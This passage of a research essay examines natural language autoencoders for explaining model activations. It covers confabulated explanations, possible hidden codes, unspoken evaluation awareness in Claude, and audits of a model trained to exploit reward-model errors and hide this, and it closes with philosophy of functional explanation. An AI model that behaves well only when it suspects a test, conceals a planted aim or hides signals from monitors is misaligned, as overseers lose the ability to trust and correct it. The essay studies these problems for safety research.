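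These edits support only the parts of the explanation that they changed. The same explanation of the rhyme mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" heading that was not in the prompt.

### Unexplained replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

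The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the reply appeared in the explanations well before the switch, but other foreign languages rarely did. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

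The data strongly corroborate what the verbalizer wrote because they exist independently of it. They don't prove that those examples caused the behaviour, which would require training a copy of the model without them. The case also shows the advantage of not having to ask a question, since nobody would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

### Invented details

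Confabulation is common in these explanations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the problem by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and check them against the text. They found several patterns:

- **Themes are more reliable than details.** Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, give the rates as 64% for claims about a theme, 28% for claims about a named person or thing, and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.
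- **Repeated claims are more reliable than single ones.** A claim that also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.
- **True claims matter more for reconstruction.** Deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. This held on average but was noisy within a single text, so the reconstructor is a poor judge of individual claims.

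The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the last result suggests that it should have gradually fallen. The warm start may be partly responsible. Claude sees the whole passage when it writes the warm-start summaries, and it includes names and quotations. The verbalizer learns to write in the same style from an activation that may not contain those details.

Accuracy got worse in later reruns on smaller open models. Zhang and Turner trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. They used ordinary summaries for one warm start and, for the other, summaries in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the accuracy of the claims in the explanations.

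| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Accuracy after warm start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second system reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though almost nothing it wrote was true. One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained a system using only the final paragraph of each summary, which was about the last word, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

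Training removes text that carries no information. In another run, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer copied this sentence at first but stopped after about an eighth of the reinforcement learning. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish between activations, though a false claim can help if it varies with the activation.

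Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained the method on three open models and evaluated four systems Anthropic had released. In the released systems, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the explanations' claims. Yet a judge model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options 97–99% of the time.

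An explanation can identify what kind of sentence a passage contains and still get the details wrong. In one example, the passage says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that someone's real name is coming, but gives it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

In all three of Lek and colleagues' reruns, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had also found that the writing got worse, but the rate of false claims did not. The studies used different models and judges, so their results may all be correct for their own settings. None of the three studies found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

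### Tests for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs conveys something about the activation. The explanation would look ordinary to readers, but the reconstructor would be using the code rather than the meaning of the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also take out ordinary information. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of hidden codes.

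The tests are good at detecting codes that depend on wording or order. They are less informative about codes in the content, because translating a false claim into French doesn't change what it claims. If the verbalizer always mentioned a made-up Portuguese fishing village for a certain kind of activation, the reconstructor could learn what the village stood for, and a translation would preserve the signal. Zhang and Turner suggest something similar as one possible reason their second system reconstructs so well.

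Copying the input is another way to get a good reconstruction without describing the model's processing. Anthropic's explanations sometimes quote the text, but they are too short to reproduce the long passages used in training. The risk of copying grows when the verbalizer receives more information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave it the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, and its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, up from 2.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without an explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

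### Why the words can't be traced to parts of the activation

The verbalizer is itself a large language model that processes the whole activation through many layers before it writes a word, so nobody can identify which part of the vector produced "rabbit" in the explanation. A sparse autoencoder feature is easier to trace, even if its label is wrong, because the feature is a known direction whose activation is simple to calculate.

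The verbalizer may also add inferences of its own. Suppose an activation encodes only that the text is a poem about a carrot and that the next line must rhyme with "grab it". A verbalizer trained on English could infer that "rabbit" fits and write that the model is planning to use it. The explanation would read the same if the model had already chosen the word. Steering with the edited explanation was useful because it tested whether the corresponding direction affected the rhyme.

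The same ambiguity affects one of the method's most impressive results. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, when a book was written, and a blogger's age. The model was almost always more accurate when it read a verbalizer's explanations of its activations than when it read the original text. The explanations clearly made useful information available, but the activations may have encoded the writer's native language itself, or only clues from which the verbalizer inferred it.

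An explanation also leaves out how earlier layers computed the information and what later layers do with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the method mainly to generate hypotheses, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which they then check in other ways. An advantage over linear methods is that the verbalizer may be able to read information that isn't stored along a single direction.

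### Changing what training rewards

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding true ones, using Claude Opus 4.8 to score each explanation against the text before the activation and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the explanations became vague. For a passage about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer named two wrong universities, while the one trained for accuracy wrote "likely university setting".

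Using the reward only for the last 50 training steps made claims more accurate without making them much vaguer, but the verbalizer became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Their improved system also reads 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier tokens, and it did better on most of their tests.

Every test score rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the verbalizer got better at revealing secret words but worse at naming the methods a model might have used to solve a maths problem, even though the reconstructions were still improving.

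Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that squared error can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor has to give a single guess of length 1, and its expected squared error is 2 with or without the explanation, because opposite directions cancel out. Training on squared error therefore doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing "horizontal".

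Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps identify the original. On the three models, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the explanations remained about as useful for most predictions.

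Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a natural language autoencoder could often, without further training, describe the activations of a lightly retrained version of its original model. When they gave it the difference between the activations of a model retrained to keep a secret word and those of the original, its text revealed the word for most of the retrained models.

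Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to produce examples instead of explanations. Given a direction, the model writes text whose activations point the same way. Anyone can check the text by running it through the original network and measuring how closely its activations match the direction, which isn't possible for a sentence about what a model is planning. The generated texts activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features that Feng had kept out of training. They matched activations better than the closest texts found by searching a large collection, and identified the concepts behind steering directions about as well as a natural language autoencoder did. But someone still has to work out what the examples have in common, and the resulting label can again be too broad.

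## When can a description of an internal state not be checked?

A description such as "the model suspects that this is a test" is much harder to check than Feng's generated texts. We might be unable to tell whether it is true for any of three reasons.

Sometimes nobody has tested the description, as with NeuronScope's label "any town or city in the world". Sometimes a rival description passes the same tests, as with the two formulas for the XOR network. Researchers then need a new case in which the rivals predict different results. A description is hardest to check when it is the only evidence of what the state was, because nobody can detect an error without something to compare it with.

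In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld use a 2005 experiment to illustrate the value of an independent record. Psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the faces on some trials, and asked for reasons. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like those for real choices. The psychologists knew these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choices.

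Only some of the claims that natural language autoencoders produce can be checked against a record. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes claims about the input text, claims about what an activation contains, and claims about the model's processing, such as what it plans or intends. A transcript can settle only claims about the input, but people who oversee AI systems usually care most about plans and intentions.

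### What reconstruction rewards

A natural language autoencoder has a built-in test, because its reconstructor must rebuild the activation from the explanation. Šekrst and Geld argue that passing this test can't show that an explanation is faithful:

1. Reconstruction rewards text that picks out the right activation.
2. Text can pick out an activation while misdescribing what it does.
3. Therefore, good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is faithful.

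One example is an explanation with two clauses. According to the first, a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and according to the second, it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first clause already gives the reconstructor everything it needs to rebuild the state's vector, the score would stay the same if we deleted the second clause or replaced it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second clause did affect the reconstruction, the score would depend on how close the rebuilt vector came to the original, whether or not the clause was true. An intervention could distinguish the versions, because suppressing a state that softens bad news should make the model blunter.

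Denamganaï proves a general result that supports the argument. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and h an activation. Now take any one-to-one rule σ that exchanges texts for other texts. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, the reconstruction is unchanged:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rule could swap "the model is being honest" and "the model is lying." Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but anyone who read the explanations as ordinary English would be misled. So no score can guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean. This doesn't show that real autoencoders drift that far from English, and the warm start and the penalty on changes of style make such drift less likely. Denamganaï also leaves open whether better reconstruction tends to go with more trustworthy text in practice.

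Experiments support the second premise, at least for claims about the input. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took explanations from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one. Reconstruction scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because reconstruction is an insensitive test. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, reconstruction recovered that topic only 28% of the time.

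Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. A separately trained reconstructor depended on them much less, which suggests that the original pair had developed a private code. Anthropic's rewriting tests found little evidence of hidden codes, but they were weak at detecting this kind of code.

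Anthropic found that deleting true claims from explanations damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This may not answer Šekrst and Geld, because the claims were all about the input. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, and Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this if the score rewards closeness instead of truth.

Steering Claude Opus 4.6 with an explanation edited to say "penalty" instead of "reward" made it give more odd numbers. This is evidence about what the state does, but it comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The state could still be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs.

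The argument is sound, but it shows only that a claim about what a state does needs other evidence. It doesn't show that most explanations are wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires an explanation to be related to the activation's meaning. As an easy first step, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the clause to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts.

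### Recognising a conversation without knowing its details

Denamganaï tested how well explanations help a reader judge specific claims. The test used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. A judge model then read the autoencoder's explanation of an activation from near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

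Some rivals may look false even to a reader with no evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge an explanation from a different conversation. If s is the normal score and s₀ is the score with the wrong explanation, then:

gain = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

A gain of 0% means the right explanation didn't help, and a gain of 100% means it led to perfect choices. The judge's gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the judge read the conversation itself, its gain was 92–100%, so the task was possible.

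The explanations were much more useful when the false options described other conversations. With those options, automatic readers using Qwen's explanations or activations had gains of 58–74%. An explanation can therefore be good enough to identify a conversation but too unreliable to establish what happened in it. This may be because training never requires the verbalizer to rule out a similar but false account.

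### Does Claude recognise tests without saying so?

A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without writing so. In a blackmail test like the one Sofroniew and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

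Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make this belief more or less likely, and checked whether the explanations changed too. For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. A grader model flagged the transcript if any of the 50 indicated awareness of a test.

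| Manipulation | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use | Compared 16 evaluations with real conversations | More than 5% of transcripts flagged in 10 evaluations; 2 of 50 flagged in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
| Steering | Pushed activations towards or away from "undergoing testing" in six evaluations | The rate rose or fell as expected in all six |
| Realistic prompts | Had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests | The rate was equal or lower in all 11, though several differences were within noise |

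In ten evaluations, the measure indicated more than 5% of the time that the model was aware of being tested. In seven of them, the model never mentioned a test in its responses. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports rates of 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on problems in the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

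Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This shows that the grader reads explanations much as people do, but not that the explanations are true. It also tells us little about false alarms in whole transcripts, because one flagged explanation out of 50 is enough. If the grader wrongly flagged only one explanation in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of transcripts:

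1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The real conversations are a better guide to false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the Claude Code rate of 4% as an approximate noise floor, but it comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Rates just above 5% are therefore weak evidence of awareness. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is much harder to attribute to noise.

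### Belief or artificial-looking prompts?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, because it changed under all three manipulations as a measure of belief should. They recommend using it only for comparisons and don't claim that it is calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but say that nobody has checked the verbalizer's description of it as a belief. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same manipulations. For example, one realistic rewrite turned a formal chemistry question with lettered options into a message beginning "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized". The rewrite makes the question seem more like a real request and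 removes its exam format, so a lower rate is expected under either reading.

Some of the flagged explanations fit the critics' reading well. One referred to a "GPQA-style question", meaning one like those in a benchmark of difficult science questions, and another to the format of SWE-bench tasks. A person can recognise an exam question in a textbook without believing they are sitting an exam. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure may also flag text about evaluation.

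The steering result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer could have detected the vector and written about testing whatever the model believed. The vector may also reflect the wording of the prompts used to derive it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built such directions for ten small open models, using 36 combinations of wordings, one announcing a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. The cosine similarity was 0.9995 between directions from the same wording but different tasks, and only 0.37 between directions from different wordings.

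### An experiment that could separate the readings

The two readings predict different results when a prompt's format doesn't match its purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, created such prompts to test linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. One probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as in earlier research. The other was also trained on casual test prompts and on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

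| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompt from a test dataset | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user request | 0% | 0% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had clearly learned to recognise the format. The other probe's success suggests that the activations also contain information about a prompt's purpose, but that probe may have learned to recognise the datasets instead. The casual test prompts were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and they may have contained nothing to suggest a test to the model.

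In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts to test whether open models could themselves tell evaluation from real use. Several models that had seemed able to do so performed at about chance on these prompts. For example, the AUROC of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508.

Format may matter less in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain how they recognised tests. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with under 5 billion parameters, but about 60% for those with around 12 billion. The larger models more often recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. The models' stated reasons may not be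 the ones that determined their answers, but the difference between smaller and larger models is grounds for not assuming that what holds for an 8-billion-parameter model also holds for Claude.

To distinguish between the readings for Claude, researchers could apply Anthropic's measure to prompts whose format and purpose conflict. For example, a student might paste in a multiple-choice homework question, which looks like an exam but comes from a real user. For the opposite case, researchers could replay a customer conversation with a credible notice that it is a test. If the explanations indicate awareness in the replayed conversation but not in the homework, format can't account for the result. If they indicate awareness only in the homework, that would support the critics.

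The notice mentions a test, so the verbalizer might only be picking up the topic. To check this, a second version should have a similar notice saying that some other system is under test. Researchers could also change "this is a test" to "this is a real user" in the explanations and steer the model with the difference. They could then see whether its behaviour changes in the same way as when they put that information in the prompt.

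That last comparison could be difficult because the belief may not have a consistent effect on behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, but it also fell to 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real. A positive result would therefore rule out the format reading, but it would not establish everything people mean by "belief".

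### Models with a planted aim

Researchers can create an independent record by giving a model a hidden aim themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide this.

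The researchers then had AI agents look for the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Because they had planted the aim themselves, they could tell whether an agent was right. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the aim 12–15% of the time without seeing any of the model's training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

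This is good evidence that the explanations can reveal a hidden aim. It is less informative about how often they would do so in a production model, for three reasons:

- Documents in the training data described the planted aim in words. An aim that arose by accident might have no ready-made description for the verbalizer to use.
- The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights also contained information from those documents. It may have supplied some of the description itself instead of reading it from the activation.
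- The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model errors. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the aim behind them. In a production model, nobody knows in advance which layer to read.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the best checks are available where people need them least. Researchers can verify explanations of ordinary behaviour by other means, and they already know the answer when they have deliberately given a model an aim. They have no such answer for a production model that might be deceiving them.

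Dingeto proposes using small additional networks during training to make the main model keep chosen information readable, so that an independent probe can later check what the verbalizer writes. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, such a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But researchers must choose the information in advance and have correct labels for it. This works for simple facts such as whether a word appears in a text, but researchers can't label whether a model secretly believes it is in a test.

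### When the explanations mention nothing worrying

The verbalizer may fail to mention a state that is present. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the verbalizer's explanations indicated this awareness less often than the model's responses did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. However, even the explanations of tokens next to the model's statement did not indicate awareness.

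Sampling alone can easily miss a brief thought. If a suspicion is visible at 10 tokens in a response of 5,000, the chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is only about 10%. Reading every token would help, but each explanation is around 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. They suggest that the trigger for a hidden behaviour could be an example.

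Denamganaï found that explanations of two models' answers left out an influence that could be checked independently. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a hint. Rerunning the models without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judge models that read them recovered little information about its influence.

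We can estimate how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that an audit finds such an aim 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability is:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

The probability has fallen only from 10% to 8.6%. The 15% comes from the best result with the planted aim, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a production model.

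## Does a role without a mechanism explain anything?

We may have good evidence for a component's role without knowing how the weights carry it out. Psychologists have long worked similarly, explaining abilities such as memory and face recognition by dividing them into simpler abilities, often without knowing which nerve cells are involved. Philosophers call this functional analysis, and Cummins's account of the assembly line is a standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether such an analysis explains anything by itself.

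### The mechanism-sketch argument

In 2011, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is really an unfinished explanation of another kind. They call it a mechanism sketch, which is a description of a mechanism that leaves gaps or covers them with vague terms such as "activate". *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* reconstructs their argument, as does Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. It goes roughly like this:

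1. A functional analysis explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler capacities.
2. Each simpler capacity must belong to a specific part of the system or arrangement of parts. Otherwise the division is arbitrary.
3. What a part does depends on its structure. An analysis therefore limits which structures could carry out the roles, and the structures limit which analyses could be true.
4. Different analyses can predict the same behaviour. We need evidence about the parts to tell which one describes the system.
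5. An analysis therefore explains a capacity only as an incomplete description of a mechanism, and structural detail completes it.

For example, an analysis of face recognition might include a store of familiar faces. To complete the sketch, neuroscientists would have to find the part of the brain that stores them and show how it does so. Piccinini and Craver say that without any commitment to such a part, the analysis is "no explanation at all".

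An analysis that assigns roles to parts is a better candidate for a sketch of a mechanism than one that only divides an ability into simpler abilities. *Psychology and Neuroscience* points out that we can divide the ability to follow a recipe into reading and recognising ingredients without mentioning any parts, because the whole person does both. Descriptions of network components do assign roles to parts. For example, "this head copies the name it attends to" identifies a part and what it does, but not how it does it.

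The fourth and fifth steps concern different qualities of an explanation. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) separates two scales that Craver uses, one running from sketches to complete models and the other from how a system could possibly work to how it actually works. A brief description can have stronger evidence behind it than a detailed one, which may be pure speculation. The fourth premise gives us a reason to want more evidence, but we need a further argument to show that we also need more detail.

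### Can behaviour confirm an analysis?

Several critics, including Barrett and Shapiro, challenge the fourth premise by arguing that functional analyses can explain without evidence from neuroscience. Rumana discusses Shapiro's example, a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1969. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers, waited, then showed them one number and asked whether it was on the list. They took equally long to answer yes and no.

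Sternberg concluded, without examining anyone's brain, that people check every entry in the list before they answer. If they checked one entry at a time and stopped at a match, a "yes" for a list of six numbers would take (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5 checks on average and a "no" would take six, so "yes" answers should be faster.

Behaviour can therefore rule out an analysis but may leave several others. Someone who compared the number with all the entries at once could also take equally long over both answers, so this result alone doesn't show that people go through the list in order. The premise is too strong if it means that behaviour can never decide between two analyses, but more plausible if it means that behaviour often can't single one out.

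Rumana defends a narrower version of the argument. To explain why "yes" answers take as long as "no" answers instead of less time, it is enough to know that people check the whole list, so the argument fails for comparisons like this one. Rumana thinks it also fails for general types of behaviour, because the same roles may explain a behaviour in systems with different structures. The argument has more force when we want to know everything that made a difference to a single event, because structure and function both matter then. Rumana notes that mechanists usually have this fuller kind of explanation in mind.

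When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The swap explains why the model gave one answer and not the other, but not how it turns a state into its capital. Explaining that would require an account of what later layers do with the features.

### Is more detail always better?

Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, argues against the idea that an explanation is worse if it leaves out structural detail. Making a description more precise narrows the set of possible systems it fits.

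For example, light receptors in the eyes of both horseshoe crabs and vertebrates inhibit their neighbours. This inhibition can explain Mach bands, the light or dark stripes that appear where a gradual change in brightness ends. The crab's eye consists of simple repeated units, while the vertebrate retina has several layers and many more types of cell. A detailed description of the crab's eye would miss what the two eyes have in common.

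Barberis presents mechanists with a dilemma. If they value generality, they should accept that a functional analysis can be a good explanation without structural detail. If they don't value it, functional analysis has different aims from mechanistic explanation and is not an unfinished version of it.

Mechanists have mostly accepted the first option. Boone and Piccinini, in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out detail, and that an abstract explanation can still be mechanistic. Craver also denies that more detail is always better, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the original argument requires. A brief description can now explain, provided it picks out real parts and the relevant ways they work together.

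A general description can mislead when it covers things with different structures. Rumana cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's example of jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike and are both tough. Kim argues that because their structures differ, we can't assume that what we learn about one will hold for the other. The same is true of the two small networks that compute |x|. "Returns the absolute value" describes both, and we can use that shared role to predict their normal outputs. But removing relu(x) changes their outputs in different ways, so we can't rely on the role to predict the effects of an intervention.

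### Are tasks independent of mechanisms?

Rumana's own objection is that a functional analysis may include the task, which isn't part of any mechanism. In Sternberg's experiment, people answered by pulling one of two levers. The correct lever depended on the numbers on the paper and the instructions, not on anything in the participant's brain. On this view, a functional analysis explains how a person's responses come to meet an external standard. The analysis has to match the steps of the task to steps in the mechanism, whereas a mechanistic explanation covers only the mechanism's steps.

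This challenges the argument's underlying assumption that both kinds of explanation describe the same things. The challenge works only if tasks are independent of mechanisms. A critic could define a person's task as whatever the brain's mechanisms do, or whatever evolution selected them to do. Rumana doesn't claim to refute that view, and concludes only that the dispute about explanation may ultimately be a dispute about tasks.

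Interpretability experiments often rely on an outside standard of this kind. "Mary" is the right ending for Wang and colleagues' sentences because of what the sentences mean, whatever GPT-2's weights are. The logit difference measures the network's performance against that standard. Even if the standard is independent, we can ask how the network meets it, and the answer may be a mechanism. Rumana's objection is a reason to keep the two kinds of explanation distinct, but it doesn't show that a role description is complete.

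### Functions and malfunctions

A rival to Cummins's definition ties a part's function to its history. Barberis calls it the etiological conception and credits it to Larry Wright, who developed it in 1973. In its evolutionary form, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts helped our ancestors survive and have descendants with hearts by pumping blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the thumping noise is a side effect. A function in this sense also explains why the part is there, which Cummins said functions could not do.

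The two views differ most clearly when a part fails. Under Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a heart that can't pump seems to have lost its function. Under the historical view, the heart still has that function and is malfunctioning.

Defenders of Cummins can reply that every ability depends on conditions. A failing heart may pump well with medication, so it can still have the function even though it needs more help than a healthy one. This reply allows for malfunction, but someone has to decide which conditions count as normal.

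The same question arises for networks. Suppose an attention head copies names, and a developer stores the network's weights less precisely to save memory. The head then receives garbled input and stops copying. If the head copies again when we restore its original input, it still has the ability, and we could count the original network's input as normal. If the change damaged the head's own weights beyond repair, the head would have no copying function under Cummins's definition. It could still have one under the historical view, but only if training counts as selection.

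### Does training count as selection?

Training usually changes each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (rate at which the error rises with the weight)

A weight has its present value partly because of how it affected the error during training. If selection requires only this, training is a form of selection. But training normally adjusts a single network, while natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce. Training also responds to a calculation of what a small change would do, whereas natural selection depends on the effects that earlier parts actually had. If selection requires reproduction, then training only resembles it.

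Even if training does count, it can be hard to say what it selected. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron that seems to detect cloudy areas in lungs but responds to markings from a particular hospital. Suppose this neuron helped with diagnosis during training, and doctors then use the network at another hospital, where the markings mean nothing. The neuron's history supports saying either that training selected it for responding to the markings, so it's working properly, or that training selected it for helping to diagnose disease, so it's malfunctioning.

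| Case | Function as contribution | Function as selected effect, if training is selection |
|---|---|---|
| A head's damaged weights stop it copying names | The head no longer has the function of copying | It may still have the function and be malfunctioning |
| A direction in an untrained network affects its output | It can have a function in whatever the network does | It has no function |
| The X-ray neuron at a new hospital | It has no function in diagnosis there | It depends on how we describe the selected effect |

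The two views also treat the Negative Name Movers differently. These heads lower the score of the right answer in Wang and colleagues' sentences. This may look like a malfunction, but the heads are doing what they were selected to do if training favoured them because they reduced errors elsewhere by suppressing words that earlier heads had promoted. Researchers could investigate this by saving copies of a network throughout training and measuring how such heads affected the error as they formed.

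A network can also make a mistake without any part malfunctioning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent an input. Researchers can test the last condition by taking the activation from an input that has the property, patching it into the model's run on an input that lacks the property, and checking whether the model treats the second input as if it had the property. If it does, the patched activation misrepresents the second input, even though every later component may be working as usual.

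### What counts as an explanation of a network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must meet four criteria:

- **Model-level.** It is about the neural network and not the software around it, such as the program that chooses a word from the network's probabilities.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real things in the model, not just to ideas that are convenient for prediction.
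- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output, with no unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

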